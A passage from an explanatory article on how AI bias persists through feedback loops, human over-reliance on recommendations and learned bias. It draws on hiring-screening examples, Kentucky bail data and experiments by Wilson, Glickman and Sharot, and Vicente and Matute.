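# How AI bias persists through feedback, human reliance and organisational routine

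## How bias passes between data, models, people and organisations

AI bias is a tendency of an automated system to err in one direction, or to treat groups of people differently without good reason. It can outlast the model that produced it, because people act on a system's recommendations, their decisions enter an organisation's records, and developers train the next model on those records. Hiring is one example. Many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* by Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how these tools scan CVs and predict job performance, and how human recruiters then review the resulting shortlist.

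In an invented but ordinary case, an engineering firm gives a developer ten years of old job applications, each marked with whether the firm hired the applicant. Its managers had tended to reject people with employment gaps, which were more common among the women than the men. The developer fits a model to these records. The model has no field for sex, but it gives lower scores to CVs with gaps, so women score lower on average.

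A woman with a two-year career break now applies and scores 58 out of 100, below the firm's cutoff of 60. The recruiter has 300 applications to review and, seeing her score is below the cutoff, never opens her CV. (Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated output.) The firm's software stores "rejected at screening". A year later, the developer retrains the model, and her CV goes into the training data as another applicant with a gap whom the firm did not want. Her record looks the same as one from a considered human decision, although nobody at the firm assessed her application.

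A more careful developer might have trained the model on job performance instead of hiring decisions. The rejected applicant's CV would then be missing from the data, because she never worked at the firm. If the firm was wrong to reject her, its records would not show it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that hiring algorithms get information only about the skills of people the employer hired. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for the people selected.

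### Two senses of bias, and one ratio

In statistics, bias is a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which averages out. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is statistically biased, but its error is not unfair to anyone. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from the statistical definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but add that it does not cover the full range of risks.

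In the other sense, which is moral and legal, bias is an unjustified difference in how a system or an organisation treats groups. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, call a technology biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes both consistent errors with no unfair result and isolated unfair results.

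The engineering firm's model may be biased in one sense and not the other. It may predict the managers' past decisions very accurately, with no statistical bias relative to those decisions, and still treat women unfairly because the managers did. The model would score well on a test of accuracy against the firm's own records.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision-maker treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The CV score would raise a question of disparate impact. A common first check is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women get an interview, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is about 0.67.

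Selection rates: men 60/200 = 30%, women 30/150 = 20%.
Impact ratio for women: 20/30 = 0.67.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 would generally count as such evidence, but the employer could still show that the screen measures something the job requires. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Schwartz and colleagues note that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice. Schwartz and colleagues add that comparisons between groups can miss a disabled applicant whom a test screens out because of the disability.

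The rule's standing is uncertain, though rescinding the guidelines would not change how the ratio is calculated. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission of its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, though the EEOC says other agencies could continue to apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission then went to the White House for review.

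The impact ratio can change between stages of the hiring process. If the developer repairs the model so that it recommends 30% of each group, 60 men and 45 women, the model's impact ratio becomes 1. But the recruiter has doubts about CVs with gaps, and interviews all 60 of the men and only 30 of the women. The interview rates are again 30% and 20%, and the ratio is back at 0.67, so the process is biased even though the model passes its test. A recruiter can also make the process fairer than the model by reading the CVs below the line and overriding the biased scores, that is, deciding against the system's recommendation.

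Schwartz and colleagues warn that users can easily come to rely too much on a tool that only advises, which then does much the same harm as one that decides. They therefore do not accept the tool's advisory role as a general defence, although vendors sometimes cite it to present a tool as less risky. So an audit of the model alone can be correct in every figure without showing how the organisation treats applicants.

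### Earlier maps of where bias comes from

Researchers were studying sources of bias beyond data and code well before modern machine learning. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) entry on algorithmic bias, which cites their paper, dates the subject's emergence as a full academic field to the late 1990s.

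Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that are usually older than the system, such as the managers' dislike of employment gaps. Technical bias comes from design choices, including the choice to divide a continuous quantity into discrete classes. The firm's cutoff at 60 does this, so a difference of two points can change a yes to a no. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. Friedman and colleagues give the example of American educational software that rewards competitive play, which disadvantages pupils from more cooperative cultures.

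"Bias in Computer Systems" traces emergent bias to a change in society's knowledge, the user population or cultural values, all of which come from outside the system. The retrained CV model fits this category only loosely, because the system's own earlier scores helped to change the data.

Schwartz and colleagues instead divide bias into systemic, statistical and computational, and human bias. Systemic bias results from how institutions operate, and it requires no conscious prejudice, only a majority following existing rules. Statistical and computational bias arises from unrepresentative samples and from how developers process data. Human bias consists of systematic errors in how individuals and groups think, including how they interpret a machine's output. In a news release on the publication, NIST illustrated the argument with an iceberg that had technical bias above the waterline and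 human and systemic bias below it.

This widens the search for causes, and it rules out an easy remedy, because knowing about a bias is not enough to control it. But the scheme is a list of sources, and even a complete list would not show what happens to a bias from one round to the next. It puts "feedback loop bias" under the statistical heading and over-reliance on automation under the human one, although in the engineering firm they are consecutive steps. The recruiter's over-reliance produces the record from which the next model learns its bias.

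### Five ways a decision can feed back

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output changes the data or behaviour that later shapes its output. Pagan and colleagues analysed such loops with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. They start with a one-way pipeline. A person with certain real characteristics comes forward from the population. The organisation records some observable features, a model turns these into a prediction, and a decision follows. An outcome appears later, and the features and outcome may become training data. The system is an open loop until the decision affects any of the other steps, which closes the loop.

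Retraining alone therefore does not create a feedback loop. If new cases enter the data regardless of the decision, the model changes over time without learning from its own output.

Pagan and colleagues distinguish five feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that the decision changes. They checked this classification against 24 papers on feedback in automated decision-making. Their examples come mostly from lending, college admissions and recommender systems, but the table applies the loops to CV screening.

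| Loop | What the decision changes | An example in CV screening | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Women hear that the firm interviews few of them and stop applying | Representation: the data under-represent a group |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Rejected applicants miss the experience the job would have given them | Historical: groups come to differ in fact |
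| Feature | The characteristics on record | A first job on the CV raises later scores, whatever the person's ability | Measurement: the record misstates the person |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A hire with a low score gets less training and then a poor rating | Measurement: the result partly reflects the decision |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Only people the firm hired have performance ratings | Representation: outcomes are missing for the rest |

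The outcome loop also occurs in lending, where a lender charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it rates as risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Researchers call a prediction performative when its use changes the outcome it is meant to predict. People may also change their behaviour deliberately. A job applicant who learns which skill the screen selects for may acquire it or merely reword the CV, and the employer may find it hard to tell which. Several loops can run at once, and a single lending system can have all five.

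Pagan and colleagues found that feedback can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, and they showed each possibility in simulations of an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled those who remained. The group with less initial interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed at about that level. In the individual simulation, recommendations shaped users' interests, and the two groups drifted to opposite extremes. In the outcome simulation, the model started unbiased but ended up overestimating one group's interest by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and underestimating the other's by about the same amount.

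The feature loop, by contrast, reduced error. The platform's records initially understated one group's interest by 0.2, but after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared because users' clicks kept supplying accurate information about what they liked. The model loop also reduced error, but unequally. Predictions for one group soon became accurate, while those for the other took much longer and improved only because noise in the records occasionally lifted one of its members over the recommendation threshold.

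These results come from invented platforms and depend on the rules the researchers chose, but the contrast between them is still useful. Feedback corrected an error when it brought in new, accurate evidence about the people concerned. The engineering firm gets no such evidence about applicants below the cutoff unless it interviews some of them.

### How large can the bias get?

A simple recurrence helps to separate a bias that levels off from one that runs away. It is an illustration and not a measured law:

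b(t+1) = g·b(t) + s

Here b(t) is the bias in round t, such as the unjustified gap, in percentage points, between men's and women's interview rates. The factor g is the share of that bias that carries over into the next round through retraining or habit. The term s is the new bias added in each round, for example by recruiters' own preferences.

If the bias settles, it has the same value b* in successive rounds, so b* = g·b* + s, which gives b* = s/(1−g). With g = 0.8 and s = 2 points, b* is 2/0.2 = 10 points. A system that starts with no bias goes to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and keeps rising towards 10. A system that starts at 20 points falls to 18, then 16.4, and also approaches 10, so the starting point affects only how long the bias takes to settle.

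The resting level is five times the bias added in each round, so small, unremarkable preferences can sustain a large gap. That level is also very sensitive to g. The same 2 points per round lead to a gap of 20 at g = 0.9 and 40 at g = 0.95. With no new bias (s = 0) and g below 1, the gap shrinks towards zero on its own.

If g is 1 or more and s is above zero, the bias in this recurrence never settles. Starting from zero, it grows by 2 points a round at g = 1 and reaches 20 after ten rounds; at g = 1.1 it reaches about 32. Real gaps cannot grow for ever, if only because no group's interview rate can fall below zero. Pagan and colleagues note that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, such as this recurrence, and that limits such as saturation can make a real system settle. Several of their simulated platforms did settle, in a biased state.

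Some researchers believe that bias is growing in the AI systems now in use. In the commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that biased outputs shape human decisions, that the results flow back into training data, and that biases "thus compound across generations". They cite several studies in which newer models showed stronger biases than older ones. (Lehr owns equity in a company that works on debiasing models.)

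A rise of that kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sequence 2, 3.6, 4.88 also rises at every step while approaching a ceiling. Researchers would have to look at the increments, which shrink when g is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training method, so the rise may not come from feedback. The commentary cites no study that follows one bias from a model's output through people's decisions into the next model's training data. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure the same bias over several rounds and know which of the new training data came from decisions that the old model had influenced.

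## Why people follow biased recommendations

The recruiter at the engineering firm could have opened the CV that scored 58. Most organisations that use AI hiring tools say they do not reject applicants without human review (80% in a survey cited by Kyra Wilson, lead researcher on a University of Washington hiring experiment). How much that review protects applicants depends on how often reviewers depart from the tool's advice, and for which applicants.

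### Errors of omission and commission

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described automation bias in the 1990s, largely from research on aircraft cockpits. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring, missing events when it gave no prompt and following its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

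The recruiter who never opens the CV of the applicant who scored 58 makes an error of omission. It would be an error of commission to read the CV of an applicant who scored 81 and invite them to interview even though they lack the engineering licence the job requires. Somebody will probably notice that error at the interview, but the omission is unlikely to be noticed by anyone checking the firm's records.

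Over-reliance on AI is now a concern well beyond aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. This edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, which the 2025 edition covered. The recruiter's case involves both human autonomy and bias.

### How a score becomes a decision

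The recruiter sees the score before the CV, so anchoring can affect their judgement. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have already seen. A recruiter who would have rated the woman with the career break at 70 may start from the score of 58, read her CV, adjust upwards and stop at 63. This can happen even to a conscientious recruiter who reads every page.

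Reading also takes time. At four minutes each, 300 CVs take 20 hours. If the recruiter reads only the 90 that score above the cutoff, the work takes six hours. This is sensible when the scores are usually right, and the recruiter may have good reason to think they are. But the recruiter doesn't read the CVs that the model wrongly scores below the cutoff, and so will seldom notice the mistake.

People also follow biased recommendations because computers seem authoritative. A recruiter may assume that a computer has weighed more evidence than any person could, and without prejudice. The model learned the managers' doubts about employment gaps from their decisions. A recruiter who shares those doubts may take a low score as independent confirmation, and so count the same opinion twice.

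All three causes end with the recruiter's decision close to the score, which makes them hard to tell apart from decisions alone.

### A screening experiment with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how closely people follow biased hiring advice. They analysed choices by 528 people in the United States recruited through the online platform Prolific. In each task, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. The researchers set that limit to allow about a minute for each serious candidate, as in real screening.

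Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose that candidate. Anyone who chose three of the four qualified men had to take two from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could calculate how often participants chose two white candidates rather than one.

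ChatGPT wrote the work histories. A separate group rated them, and the researchers used the four most similar in quality for each job. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled race. Half of the 16 occupations were well-paid "high-status" jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid "low-status" ones, such as housekeeper.

Each participant did one task without AI and then three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers generated the recommendations themselves. For moderate bias, they had three language models rank CVs and copied the models' average preference for white candidates. They also made a version that favoured the other group equally. For severe bias, they recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. Participants completed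 2,300 tasks. The researchers kept 1,526 after removing those with failed attention checks and those in which the researchers' own error had produced the wrong rate of recommendations.

The table gives the probability that white candidates were in the majority, first in the AI's recommendations and then in people's choices.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
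|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .493 | – | .414 |
| Neutral | .500 | .488 | .500 | .537 |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | .737 | .750 | .765 | .704 |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 1.000 | .904 | 1.000 | .848 |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | .263 | .250 | .235 | .227 |
| Severe bias against white candidates | .000 | .093 | .000 | .138 |

For high-status jobs, participants without AI favoured white candidates about half the time. Severely biased AI recommendations raised that probability by 41 percentage points when they favoured white candidates and lowered it by 40 when they were biased against them. If participants had only used the advice as an excuse for a preference they already held, the shift should have been much larger in one direction than the other.

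Thinking the advice was poor did little to protect people from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations were severely biased against those candidates. Neither hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, nor stated beliefs about race and status helped predict people's choices. These comparisons were exploratory, so the findings are tentative.

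Before the screening tasks, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links, for example, white faces with high status. The University of Washington reports that bias dropped 13% in this group, but the evidence for this is limited. Wilson and colleagues found that the order of the tasks changed how people treated high-status and low-status jobs, but no follow-up comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. They also did not report that people who took the test first followed the AI less closely. The test may have made choices less stereotyped overall without making people more sceptical of the AI's advice.

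### Why severe bias met slightly more resistance

Participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's under moderate bias, but somewhat less biased than the AI's under severe bias. The University of Washington's account quotes Wilson's explanation: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Under severe bias, a participant could see at a glance that the AI had recommended both white candidates and neither Black candidate. A moderate preference is a rate across many tasks, and each participant saw only one task at that level.

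People may recognise and discount a familiar prejudice but miss an equally strong bias in an unfamiliar direction. There is some support for this among participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them. Their choices moved by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for the well-paid jobs and the others for the poorly paid ones, but by 49.3% when it ran against those stereotypes.

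Simple arithmetic could account for much of the pattern, though. Suppose participants follow the AI in a fixed share a of tasks and otherwise choose as they would without it. If r is the rate at which the AI favours white candidates, the rate p at which people favour them for high-status jobs is:

p = a·r + (1−a)·0.493

With a = 0.81, p is .904 when r is 1 and .094 when r is 0, both within .001 of the experiment's figures. So a constant habit of following the AI about four times in five would produce both of the severe results, without any special resistance to obvious bias. The same habit predicts .69 and .31 for the moderate conditions, where the observed figures were .75 and .25. Participants followed moderate bias a little more closely than a constant habit implies, as Wilson's explanation would predict. But this six-point difference could easily be chance, because even the study's 24-point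 gap between neutral advice and moderate bias against white candidates fell just short of statistical significance.

The design also made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing in quality by accepting the recommendations and had few other grounds for choosing. The effect would probably be smaller if one candidate were clearly better. Participants were paid online volunteers, many with little or no hiring experience, and they knew that nobody would get or lose a job. Professionals with a reputation at stake might take more care, and a European Commission experiment with hiring and banking professionals bears on this possibility. The only task without AI came first, so the results cannot show whether the advice had a lasting effect on anyone's judgement.

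### Following advice only when it fits

A recruiter might also follow some recommendations and reject others, depending on who the applicant is. People show selective adherence when they accept advice that agrees with their existing views and reject advice that doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023.

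Researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as would be expected if people defer to machines as such. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

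A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence in this research therefore comes from the second experiment.

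The two teams asked different questions, so these results conflict less with those of Wilson and colleagues than they appear to. Wilson and colleagues compared biased AI advice with neutral advice or none, but never with the same advice from a person. Their participants might have followed a biased colleague just as closely. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice changes choices, but it provides little evidence about whether people give more weight to advice because it comes from a machine. The Dutch participants also had evidence that contradicted the prediction, whereas the American participants had four equally good CVs and a deadline. People with no other reason to choose between candidates are likely to rely on whatever advice they have.

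Professional judgement can also determine which advice people accept. In *'Just like I thought'*, researchers gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Such officers could catch a faulty recommendation that clashed with what they knew, but they could also reject a correct one that clashed with a prejudice, so a fair system would not necessarily make their decisions fair.

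### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges used predictions of reoffending when sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges who used the predictions gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But a score also gives judges new information, so they may be responding to that information rather than deferring to a recommendation. To isolate the effect of a recommendation, researchers need a case where the recommendation changed but the information did not.

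From March 2011, court officers in Kentucky used a checklist to score each arrested person from 0 to 24 on the risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial. Scores below 14 counted as low or moderate risk. An officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

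Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the high-risk cases as a comparison group. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Part of that rise may have come from information about risk rather than the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cutoff.

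A further test covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors on the checklist. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave the judge no new information. The share of lenient decisions still rose from 66% to about 81%.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone without money bail risks public criticism if that person commits a crime, but can point out that the legislature recommended the decision. Kentucky's judges are elected, which gives the argument some force. Judges may also have agreed with the recommendation because it was less trouble than departing from it, which required them to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some may have thought it right to follow the legislature. The study shows convincingly that recommendations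 have an effect of their own, but it cannot establish how much of that effect comes from protection from blame.

If blame does matter, it would work against applicants in the engineering firm. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decision-makers' mistakes are visible only when they choose the lenient action and something goes wrong. In Kentucky the recommendation protected decision-makers from blame for leniency, which offset this pressure towards harshness. A low CV score would add to the pressure. A recruiter who overrides the score and interviews a weak candidate has a visible mistake to explain, but will probably never hear about a good candidate they rejected because of a low score.

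### Equal advice, unequal results

Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation unevenly. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to receive it, although everyone in that range had the same recommendation.

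The recommendations contained some disparity, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average and fewer of them qualified for a lenient recommendation. Had judges followed the recommendations in every case, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Nearly two thirds of the gap came from how judges used the recommendations.

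The racial difference in responses to the recommendation seems to come mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following it for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to respond less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Albright suggests that they may have expected less political cover from it in racially mixed places, but did not measure those expectations. The 2025 version of the paper leaves this racial analysis out of its main text, so the analysis has been refined less than the main result.

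An invented example with two judges shows how such a gap can arise. Each hears 1,000 cases in which the law recommends lenient bail, and each used to grant it to 30% of defendants of either race. Judge A works in a county where 50 of the 1,000 defendants are Black, and raises the rate to 50% for everyone. Judge B works where 300 are Black, and raises it to 35% for everyone. Across both counties, the rates are now:

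White defendants: (950 × 50% + 700 × 35%) / 1,650 = 43.6%.
Black defendants: (50 × 50% + 300 × 35%) / 350 = 37.1%.

The advice was the same for all 2,000 defendants, and both judges became more lenient towards both groups, but a racial gap of 6.5 points opened where there had been none. An auditor who examined either judge's decisions alone would find no racial difference.

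## How people learn a bias from AI and keep it

Suppose the engineering firm switches off its screening model and the recruiter goes back to reading CVs without scores. After a year of seeing low scores next to career breaks, the recruiter might still mark down applicants who have them. This would be an inherited bias, one that a person learned from an AI system and still shows when working without it. A recruiter who had only been copying the scores would return to their old judgements. Inherited bias also differs from a loss of professional skill, which makes judgement worse but doesn't necessarily bias it in the same direction as the AI.

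Many experiments on biased advice cannot separate copying from learning, because they record decisions while the advice is in view. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted their first impressions of strangers' faces. When an AI recommended traits stereotypical of the stranger's sex, the choices became more stereotyped than they had been without advice. When it recommended the opposite traits, the bias reversed. The participants may have seen the faces differently, or they may simply have accepted the suggestions. To detect learning, researchers have to ask for a judgement before showing the AI's advice on that case, or take the AI away.

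In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 participants each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. In a survey after they had finished writing, the opinions of those who used the assistant had shifted towards its side. Writing an argument can persuade the writer regardless of who suggested the words, so the shift may not be specific to AI.

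### From people to a network and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people learn a bias from AI in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a small statistical bias.

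The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly split. It classed 65% of them as more sad.

Next, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they copied its answer in 33% of cases. Their initial answers tested whether they had also learned its bias, because they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of initial answers that were "more sad" averaged 56.3%. It rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from the participants' own baseline to the network's 65%.

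Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their experiment covers only the transfer of bias from people to an AI and from the AI to new participants. They did not train a second network on the new participants' answers.

### Why the network exaggerated a small bias

Although the network was trained to match people's answers, it reached 65% rather than their 53%. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained it on labels with different amounts of noise. The table gives bias in percentage points above an even split.

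| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True labels, 3% of them switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels, tilted towards "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

Training rewards a network for matching the labels. If the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the best strategy is to always give the more common label. Answering "more sad" every time matches 53% of the labels, and any mixture of answers matches fewer. The network did this, which turned a 3-point bias into the largest bias possible. When nearly all the labels are correct, the network can predict almost every label from the faces, so a slight bias in the labels has little effect. The participants' answers fell between these two cases. They were right only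 63% of the time, so for many arrays the two labels were almost equally likely, and the network tended to answer "more sad" for those.

Some of the exaggeration comes from making the network choose a label instead of giving a probability. A well-calibrated network trained on the random labels would give every array a 53% chance of being labelled "more sad", which is no more biased than the labels. Counting every 53% as a yes turns that 3-point bias into a 50-point one. A screening model with a cutoff also turns a score into a yes or no. If managers' past decisions were erratic and slightly biased against applicants with career breaks, the cutoff could make that bias much larger, unless the CVs contained enough other information to decide most cases.

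### The same answers under a different label

People who learned from other people did not exaggerate the bias. In a human-only version, 50 participants saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people saw this second group's answers in place of the network's, and the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%.

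In this comparison, the network's answers were more biased than people's, and participants also knew the answers came from an AI. To separate the two effects, Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups about where the answers came from.

| Who produced the answers | Who participants thought produced them | Rise in bias of initial answers (points) | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
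| AI | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| AI | A person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Participants switched to the network's answer about twice as often when they knew it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such deference to an algorithm in the Netherlands, perhaps because their participants had more information to judge from than a half-second look at some faces.

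How much bias people learned depended more on the answers themselves than on the label saying where they came from. Averaged over the whole session, the learned bias was significantly larger with the network's answers than with people's. The label had no significant effect on that average, but it did affect how the bias grew from block to block. So if people are told that a recommendation came from a colleague, they might copy it much less often but still learn from it.

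### Accurate advice and biased pictures

The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm always gave the correct figure, and another gave figures about 25 points too high on average. Participants gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's answer. With the biased algorithm, they overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 when they had worked alone. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

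These are small effects after 30 trials with each algorithm. They were larger in follow-up experiments in which people used a single algorithm for five blocks, where bias rose by 5.0 points and error fell by 3.6. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. An organisation therefore could not find out by asking its staff how much they had learned from a biased system.

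Participants never saw the right answers, so the algorithm's answers were their only feedback. Someone who thinks a machine counts dots better than they do has good reason to learn from it, and Glickman and Sharot accept that this can be rational. The recruiter is in a similar position with applicants below the cutoff, because the firm never sees how they later perform at work.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44% of these jobs. Participants looked at sets of six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose the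 white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

Participants saw no advice on the screen during the second round, so they were not copying it. But they knew that the images were meant to show financial managers, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They also answered almost immediately after seeing the images.

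### Errors that continue without the AI

Unlike the participants who judged faces and dots, those in Vicente and Matute's (2023) *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* had a rule for checking the AI's answers. They looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the others a majority of light cells did. A simulated AI recommended the correct answer for every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light cells, for which it was always wrong.

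In an experiment with 199 participants, those without the AI misclassified 6% of the 40/60 samples, while those with it misclassified 35%. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for those who had never had it, so a little under half of the extra error remained. The standard deviation in the group that had used the AI was 31 points, which suggests that many of them made few of these errors and a minority made a great many.

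In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell less after the AI was switched off. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37% of the 40/60 samples while it was on and 33% once it was off, even though the screen told them that it was off. The other participants worked alone first and misclassified only 7%, but their error rate also rose to 37% when the AI was switched on. These errors occurred even though 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

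Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who have relied on an AI may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. If attention were the only problem, the errors should have faded during the unassisted trials, but in the experiment with 197 people they did not fall significantly. Responses to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells also point to learning. These samples had no correct answer and the AI had never given advice on them, but people who had used it classified 3.7 out of five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among people who had not used it yet.

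### Can a warning prevent it?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the tissue task with information about the AI's reliability. In one experiment, some students heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some heard that 80% were correct, and some heard nothing about its accuracy. Two later experiments recruited participants online and used a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The table gives error rates for the samples on which the AI was always wrong. The rates for the 198-person experiment are approximate averages of two versions of the task.

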